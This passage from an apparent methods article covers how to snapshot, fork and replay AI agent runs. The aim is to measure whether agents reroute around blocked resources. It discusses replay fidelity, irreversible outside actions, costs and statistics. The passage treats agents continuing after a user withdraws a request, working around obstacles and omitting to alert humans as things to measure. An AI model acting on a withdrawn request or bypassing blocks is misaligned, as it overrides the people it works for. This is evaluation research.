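In the same study, restoring snapshots did worse than starting again. Graviet and Shah chose five medium-difficulty tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and fixed the protocol in advance. They ran each task with five seeds. For each seed, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 had a million tokens for either three fresh attempts or one attempt and up to two continuations from promising snapshots of it. The agent solved 17 of the 25 cases with fresh attempts and 6 with snapshots.

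The continuations received the saved machine but none of the earlier agent's history. One used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, with much of that spent working out how the project was organised and what the previous agent had been doing. A successful fresh attempt took about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps. Some continuations also inherited plausible but wrong code and kept editing around it.

We can't attribute the whole gap to missing history, because the snapshot method also split its budget between attempts and picked snapshots using weak signs of progress, such as file edits. The restores themselves did not fail. In a follow-up on one task, continuations turned 67% of the failed attempts into successes, compared with an overall success rate of 38% for fresh attempts.

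The drawback for a rerouting test is that an agent without the history, like one that starts from scratch, has no plan to abandon. If it gives up when the mirror is down, it may not have known how close the service was to passing its check.

### What no restore can undo

The saves in the table all cover only what is on the machine. Restoring one doesn't unsend an email, and the recipient may already have acted on it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets the school's approval for a single purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the saved state to consider another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

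Zheng and colleagues propose a separate record of authorisations that a restore doesn't erase and the agent can't edit. The record has to link each call to the real-world action it refers to. Without that link, the software can't determine whether a restored call to approve purchase 42 repeats the old approval or requests a new one. They proved properties of their checker and ran it on small test cases, without a live agent.

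Forking makes the problem worse because every continuation acts on the same outside world. Suppose the web-service agent registers the service's name in a public directory. The first continuation succeeds, but the next 39 get an error because the name is taken. They would face an obstacle that wasn't in the original run, and some would find a way around it.

Planarian can undo some remote changes. It places a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the agent and a remote database. When the agent changes a record, the proxy stores the old values, makes the change, and logs the affected rows, all in one transaction. To go back, it works through the log in reverse, restoring altered and deleted rows and removing added ones. This works only if nobody else has changed the same data in the meantime, and the prototype handles only SQL databases.

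Several of Planarian's design choices make sense for recovery but would complicate a test for rerouting. It rejects any request that it can't undo, which could block the route an agent had just found. It also bars a forked sandbox from using a remote service that can undo changes but can't branch, since two branches would otherwise alter the same records. A researcher would have to run the continuations one after another and roll back between them, or use a database that can branch, such as Neon or Dolt. After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's history from after the save and adds a description of the restored state, so the researcher would have to restore the history as it was at the save.

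When a third-party service has no undo operation, the only safe option is to block the agent's access to it and provide a substitute.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Even inside the sandbox, a run can continue differently from a snapshot that looks perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling benchmark. They compared 24 mid-run states using a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the saved data changes. A script containing the right answers, with no language model involved, continued from each state and retried failed calls, making up to ten attempts per square.

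The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random. It determines whether each call fails by taking the next number from a random stream, a sequence fixed by its seed. The snapshot did not record the run's position in that sequence. The table shows how many of the 24 states continued differently at each of two failure rates when each state had its own seed.

| Comparison | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
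|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot with its place in the random stream | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the live run had used 30 random numbers when it was saved, so its next tool call takes the 31st. A restored copy starts in a new process with the same seed, so its next call takes a number from near the start of the sequence. All five copies restart the sequence this way and hit the same failures, so they agree perfectly with one another but disagree with the live run. Comparing the copies only with each other can't reveal an omission they all share. The comparison has to include a continuation that never went through the snapshot, either the live run or a state rebuilt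 by prefix re-execution.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp left the processes unseeded, the five copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so comparing copies would have caught the fault that seeding hid. With the benchmark's single fixed seed instead of one per state, restored snapshots differed from the live run in 18 and 24 of the 24 states. That version contained only four distinct live sequences of failures, so it provides less information than 24 distinct sequences would. The researchers chose the version with separate seeds as their main result after seeing both.

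The final score was the same in every condition because the script retried until a call succeeded, so an extra failure only added another attempt. A researcher who checked only the final grid would have concluded that every restore was perfect. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports a similar case with a model in place of the script. In all three trials on a trading record with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record, but it also called a tool to alert a human in only one of them.

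A test for rerouting is especially vulnerable to differences between the saved and restored environments, because it concerns the agent's path as well as the end it reaches. A chance failure while downloading a package could lead an agent to build it from source instead, and the acceptance check would pass either way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the differences they found would alter a model's behaviour.

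They propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored continuations match a reference continuation when a fixed script drives both. In this experiment the naive snapshots would have scored 15 of 24 (63%) and 4 of 24 (17%), and the repaired ones 24 of 24. Even if the 24 states had been a random sample, which they weren't, a perfect score would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 14%. The certificate also covers only the parts of the environment that the script touches. Shah likewise recommends reporting how often a replay matches the original actions, but gives no such figure for *Causal Agent Replay*.

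Matching fingerprints of the commands do not show that two environments are in the same state, because the same commands can produce different states if any of them involves chance. Min and colleagues checked only that both arms of their AppWorld experiment re-executed identical commands.

Saving the place in the random stream is the right fix for reproducing a particular run, but it causes a problem when estimating a rate. Forty continuations that resume at the same place will meet the same "random" tool failures for as long as they make the same calls, so the whole arm's result depends on one sequence of random draws. It is better to give each continuation in an arm its own seed and reuse the same set of seeds in the other arms.

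### Clocks, live pages and rate limits

Randomness inside the sandbox is the easiest to control, but much of the variation comes from outside it or from the passage of time. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly outside services change. They repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs that had used live servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result as before. The rate was 90% for developer tools, whose content is versioned, and 19 to 25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results.

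Only 0.4% of the completed calls showed a clear breakage, such as a changed data format. Nearly all the rest succeeded and returned something different, so a researcher who looked for error messages would have missed most of the change. (Another 320 calls failed for reasons the team couldn't determine.)

A restored machine may also have the wrong time. If its clock jumps from the moment of the save to the present, login tokens may have expired. If the researcher freezes the clock, programs that wait for a timeout may wait forever. Taking snapshots can also shift the timing of a game's frames. Guo and colleagues checked for this in *Planarian* and found that, in a Mario game, an agent whose software took snapshots but never returned to one scored higher than an agent without snapshots.

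The more continuations a researcher runs, the more likely they are to hit rate limits. Two hundred continuations from one internet address could use up a quota that the original run never came near. If all the unchanged forks run first, more requests are refused in the blocked arm, and the effect of the quota looks like an effect of the block. Running forks from both arms in random order spreads the refusals evenly but doesn't remove them.

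Researchers can seed the random draws, simulate outside services, or record the results of the original calls and replay them. These methods differ most in what happens when the agent does something it didn't do in the original run.

| Method | What it holds steady | If the agent tries a new route |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | Random draws inside the sandbox | The route works, but draws may fall on different calls |
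| Simulated tools | The whole simulated service | The route works if the simulation includes it |
| Recorded outputs | Results of the original run's calls | No result exists |
| Live services | Nothing | The route works, but answers may have changed |

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a runtime, designed by Nakajima, that reuses recorded outputs. The software stores each tool result under a hash of the tool's name and arguments. If the agent later calls the same tool with the same arguments, it gets the stored result and the tool does not run. The program around the model must also take times, random numbers and new identifiers from the record. In a strict mode, the software reruns everything and stops at the first event that differs from the record. This detects a component that reads the real clock instead of the recorded time, which an ordinary replay would miss.

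Recorded outputs work well for the part of a run before the fork, where every call should match the recording, and for services that the agent only reads from. They work badly for calls that change something, such as adding a row to a database, because replaying the recorded response doesn't make the change. A store that looks up results by the request alone can also return an old directory listing after the directory has changed.

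### Calls that nobody recorded

An agent that reroutes makes calls that the original run didn't make, so the recording has no outputs for the calls a rerouting test is meant to examine. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, which compares models on recorded results so that every model faces the same environment. A call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so a model that takes an unrecorded route fails the task even if the route would have worked. The benchmark accepts alternative tools where it lists them as equivalent, but only 15.5% of its required tool effects have more than one accepted tool.

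This failure affects the arms unequally. The unchanged fork mostly repeats calls that are on record, while the blocked arm mostly doesn't, so subtracting one from the other leaves the bias in place. If an agent finds a workable new route in a share $r$ of blocked continuations, and the stored results cover a share $c$ of those routes, the measured rerouting rate is

$$P_{\text{measured}} = r\,c.$$

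If the recordings covered 30% of an agent's routes, an agent that reroutes 80% of the time would appear to do so only 24% of the time. It would also meet a series of unexplained errors, which might lead it to conclude that nothing works and stop.

When a request has no exact match, some systems return the stored result of the most similar request. This avoids an error but can mislead the agent. For example, a request to a second mirror might return the failure recorded for the first, so the researcher would have unintentionally blocked both.

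Running the real tools inside the sandbox avoids most of this. For the web service, a researcher can copy two or three package mirrors, including the packages' source code, onto a server in the test network and freeze them. The agent can then request any package from any mirror, in any order, and every continuation gets the same versions. The copies need to include whatever the likely alternative routes require, such as a compiler's own dependencies. Researchers should separately count any requests that the test network can't answer, because a route that failed for lack of a simulation is not evidence about the agent.

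### Checking a restore before interpreting any result

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose accepting a saved state only if five restored copies have identical hashes and final scores, and a restored continuation with an unedited history matches one that never went through the snapshot. They have not yet applied this rule in a full experiment. The procedure below extends the rule to the web service.

1. **List everything the run depends on.** This includes files inside and outside the repository, running programs, the clock, random streams and every remote address the agent has contacted. For each one, decide whether to save it, simulate it or cut it off.

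2. **Save between tool calls.** Wait until no command or request is still in progress, and save the history, the disk, the memory and the random streams at the same point.

3. **Write a probe without a model.** The probe is a fixed list of commands that exercises the environment. It should follow the agent's original route and at least one alternative, such as building the package from source. A probe that only downloads from the mirror would never reveal a broken compiler.

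4. **Compare five restored copies with an independent reference.** Run the probe on each copy and on either the live machine or one rebuilt by prefix re-execution. Compare every tool result, not only the final check, and set the acceptable rate of agreement beforehand. Count the restores that crash or never start.

5. **Break a copy on purpose.** Delete a row from the database, change one setting or move the random stream forward, and confirm that the comparison notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's hash check caught all 45 of the single changes they made to saved data, yet it missed the random stream, because the stream was never part of that data. The deliberate faults should therefore include some that the snapshot doesn't store.

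6. **Put the agent back.** Continue each saved run once with nothing changed, and compare the pass rate and the routes with those of the original runs. With 100 saved runs and a pass rate of about 85%, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 10 points either side, so a smaller distortion could go unnoticed. The researcher has to pick these runs without looking at how they ended. If all of them had originally passed, the restored ones would do worse by chance alone.

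7. **Check for leaks between continuations.** Restore a fresh copy after the last continuation and run the probe again. If its results have changed since step 4, something outside the snapshot has carried over, such as a shared file, a used-up quota or a name registered on a remote server.

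## What many replays cost

Even with a snapshot that passes these checks, it takes about 40 continuations per arm to detect a 30-point difference. Each continuation requires the model to re-read the history before writing each new reply, a computer to restore the environment, and a disk to store the snapshots. Most recent systems reduce the resources needed for restoring and storage, although the model's reading and writing usually account for most of the total.

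In *Shepherd*, Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026) timed 17 turns of an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 on command-line tasks. Model calls took 5.4 seconds on average and tool calls took 0.2 seconds. The model accounted for about 98% of the time. Those tasks used light commands, and an agent that compiles a package will spend much longer waiting for its tools.

### Rebuilding a state or loading it

With prefix re-execution, every continuation repeats the earlier commands. If command $i$ takes $e_i$ seconds and the fork is at step $t$, then $n$ continuations need

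$$n\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i \quad\text{seconds, against}\quad s + n\,r$$

for a snapshot that takes $s$ seconds to save and $r$ to load. Only the first total grows with the length of the earlier run. Forty commands of 0.2 seconds each would take 8 seconds to repeat, which hardly matters. If one of them is a ten-minute installation, 160 continuations need about 27 hours of machine time just to reach the fork.

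In *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026), a program that checks mathematical proofs went back to one of 200 proof states in a median of 4 milliseconds from a checkpoint and 30 to 35 seconds by replaying the earlier commands. Neither method requires paying again for the model's earlier replies. Zhuang and colleagues, for instance, return them from a log without contacting the model's provider.

Loading time depends on how much the earlier steps changed, not on how many steps there were. Xu and colleagues measured the combined time of a save and a restore on six tools.

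| Tool | Nothing changed | 2 GB of memory changed | 2 GB of files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU (memory only) | 0.06 s | 1.4 s | Not saved |
| Docker (files only) | 0.4 s | Not saved | 6.9 s |
| Podman (files only) | 0.8 s | Not saved | 12.9 s |
| Checkpoint-lite (both) | 0.4 s | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Podman with CRIU (both) | 1.7 s | 18.2 s | 26.6 s |
| Amazon virtual machine | 353 s | Not measured | Not measured |

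In later tests reported in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Checkpoint-lite, the researchers' own tool, saved files alone in 66 milliseconds, whatever their size.

DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, has since released two open-source systems. StateFork gives an agent the same commands for saving and restoring whether the environment runs in Docker, a virtual machine or something else, so a researcher can compare these backends on the same task. Waypoint, the fast backend, is Checkpoint-lite under a new name (DAPLab, *Waypoint*, 2026). It saves the open terminal session as well as files and memory.

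On Terminal-Bench, 20 fresh attempts per task solved under 30% of tasks after more than two hours. A search that branched from saved states in Waypoint reached the same accuracy in under ten minutes. The search also chose which states to continue from, so the gap doesn't measure how much time forking alone saves. Waypoint makes restoring a state faster, but each new model call costs as much as before.

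Shepherd, the system Yu and colleagues built, forks the files and the agent together. A fork took 134 to 143 milliseconds on images from 42 MB to 5.8 GB, about a fifth as long as a Docker commit. A full copy of the largest image took 53 seconds.

Fast systems also need little storage, because they keep only what has changed. In a test by Yu and colleagues, Shepherd stored 800 MB when a program wrote 800 MB, and about 8 KB when it wrote 8 KB. At 200 MB per continuation, 160 continuations would take 32 GB, whereas full copies of the 5.8 GB image, at 8.3 GB each, would take 1.3 TB. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a method for when even the changes are too large to keep in memory, which is to keep a few snapshots and rerun the commands between them while the model generates its next reply.

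Some snapshots are easier to save because they leave out part of the system's state. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that can save after every turn because it stores only files, which is safe because it forbids background processes. Under that rule, the web service couldn't keep running between the agent's commands, so a researcher who adopted the system would be testing the agent on a different task.

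### Re-reading the history

The scaffold re-sends the history at every step, but with prompt caching, a provider can store its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Forks suit caching well because their histories are identical up to the fork.

Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with Haiku 4.5. With one continuation from a saved point, an average of 86% of the prompt came from the cache. With two or more, about 95% did, and the cost fell by about 70%. The second continuation helps because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on Haiku 4.5 and a fortieth on the newest models listed.

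If the agent in the arm with the blocked mirror spends ten minutes building a package from source, the stored calculations may pass their five-minute limit and expire, so that arm can cost more per step than the unchanged fork. Storage for an hour is available at twice the input price. Editing the history also means that everything after the edit is new to the cache, but only the first continuation in that arm incurs the extra cost.

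Caching should introduce little bias because it doesn't change the text the model receives, but *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing stored calculations can alter a reply. Running continuations from all the arms in mixed order keeps one arm from reusing more stored calculations than another.

### Reusing the early part of a run

Forking also avoids repeating the model calls made before the fork. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) measures this saving with DIVERT, a system for finding failures in customer-service agents. DIVERT saves the full state before each message from a simulated customer. A language model then picks the message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour and writes three alternatives. DIVERT restores the state saved before that message, sends the alternative least like the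 original, and continues the conversation.

On airline tasks, the agent wrote an average of 4,069 tokens in a full conversation and 3,273 under DIVERT, or 19.6% fewer. The simulated customer and the evaluation software together used 564 fewer tokens, but choosing and writing the new message took 430, so the net saving was about 930 tokens per branch. These figures exclude re-reading the history, and Nakash and colleagues did not measure savings from caching.

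Reusing early turns can cause testers to miss failures. With 12 full conversations per task, the researchers found failures in an average of 78 tasks per domain. When they replaced four of the 12 with continuations from saved points and let the customer carry on normally, the number fell to 75. The difference is small, but a drop makes sense because a continuation can't reveal a failure that would have begun in the turns it reuses. When the continuations used DIVERT's altered messages instead, the number rose to 81. Because those messages are meant to provoke failures, the failure rate in these branches doesn't estimate the agent's usual failure rate.

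Savings were also modest in *SWE-Replay* (2026), where coding agents branched from steps of earlier attempts. With Gemini 3 Pro, the cost per task fell from $2.88 to $2.38 at almost the same success rate. The agent still had to generate everything after the branch, and no method of restoring a saved state removes that expense.

### The bill for the web service

Suppose a researcher runs four arms from step 40: the unchanged fork, the unreachable mirror, the deleted database, and the unreachable mirror with the request withdrawn. Each arm has 40 continuations of up to 60 further steps, and the history averages 30,000 tokens per call. One fork point then needs

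$$4 \times 40 \times 60 = 9{,}600 \text{ model calls}, \qquad 9{,}600 \times 30{,}000 = 288 \text{ million input tokens}.$$

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Without caching, the input costs $2,304. At 500 tokens per reply, the output adds $192.

The input costs about 199 dollars when 95% of it is read from the cache and the rest is stored at 1.25 times the input price. The output still costs 192 dollars, so its share of the bill rises from 8% to almost half. The table shows how the bill changes with more fork points and with continuations that finish before their limit.

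| Design | Model calls | Input tokens | Dollars, no caching | Dollars, 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fork point | 9,600 | 288 million | 2,496 | 391 |
| Three fork points | 28,800 | 864 million | 7,488 | 1,172 |
| Three fork points, 36 steps on average | 17,280 | 518 million | 4,493 | 703 |

The last row assumes the same average history length. The real saving would be somewhat larger, because the avoided steps have the longest histories.

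Restoring the environment adds little time here if the tool is fast. At Shepherd's speed, 160 restores take 23 seconds in total, while 9,600 model calls at 5.4 seconds each take over 14 hours if they run one after another. On the Amazon virtual machines, the same restores would take 353 seconds each and add almost 16 hours.

Ending continuations early can bias the comparison between arms. Building a package from source takes more steps than downloading it, so a limit of 30 steps might barely affect the unchanged fork but cause many slow reroutes to be counted as failures. The researcher should base the limit on a trial run of the longest plausible route. Ending a continuation as soon as the acceptance check passes doesn't affect the pass rate, but it cuts off the closing message, where the agent might have told the user about the blocked mirror.

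Running replays on a smaller model also saves money. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, a quarter of Fable 5.2's prices. Sonnet is useful for finding faults in the set-up, but its rerouting rate is weak evidence of Fable's.

### Spending a fixed budget

A pilot can show which fork points are worth a full experiment. Ten unchanged continuations use at most 600 calls, about 6% of the full design for one fork point. The researcher might keep a fork point only if at least eight of the ten pass the acceptance check. This rule would keep a state with a true pass rate of 85% in 82% of pilots, and one with a true rate of 60% in 17% of pilots.

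Dropping a fork point avoids running its 120 changed continuations, but the remaining states may have easier tasks or more ways to finish. Pilot runs from those states will also, on average, have gone better than further runs would, so the unchanged arm needs fresh continuations rather than reusing the pilot runs.

Once a fork point works, adding original runs is usually more informative than adding forks of the same run. With a correlation of 0.2 within each run, 40 continuations are equivalent to about 4.5 independent observations if they all come from one run, and about 33 if they come in pairs from 20 runs. The 19 extra runs need 40 calls each to reach step 40, so they add 760 calls, only 8% more than the original 9,600 calls.

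The best number of forks depends on the cost of preparing each run. If a new run costs $c_{\text{run}}$, a continuation costs $c_{\text{fork}}$, and $r$ is now the correlation within a run, the most precise estimate of one arm's pass rate for a given budget comes from about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{fork}}}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

continuations per run. With 40 calls to reach the fork, 60 calls per continuation and $r=0.2$, that is between one and two. If checking each snapshot costs as much as another 1,000 calls, it rises to about eight. Forking one run many times is still the right choice when the question is about that run, for example after an accident.

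Graviet and Shah likewise generalise from tasks rather than single attempts. Many of their continuations ran out of tokens because they shared a budget with the first attempt. In a rerouting test, each continuation should have its own token budget, or an early reroute that uses many tokens could leave later agents too few to succeed.

The researcher can also stop collecting data early if the result is already clear, but has to write down the stopping rule before the first continuation. Checking for a p-value below 0.05 after 10, 20, 30 and 40 continuations per arm, and stopping the first time one appears, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 13%. Lowering the threshold to 0.018 at every check brings that chance back to about 5%.

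In the two arms with the mirror unreachable, suppose 7 of the first 10 agents pass when the request stands and 1 of 10 passes when the user has withdrawn it. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 0.02, and the experiment continues. If the counts reach 13 and 2 out of 20, the p-value is 0.0008 and the researcher can stop, saving up to 2,400 calls. The measured gap will tend to be too large, because the rule stops the experiment when chance has favoured a big difference. A researcher who needs to measure the effect accurately, not just show that it exists, should run all 40.
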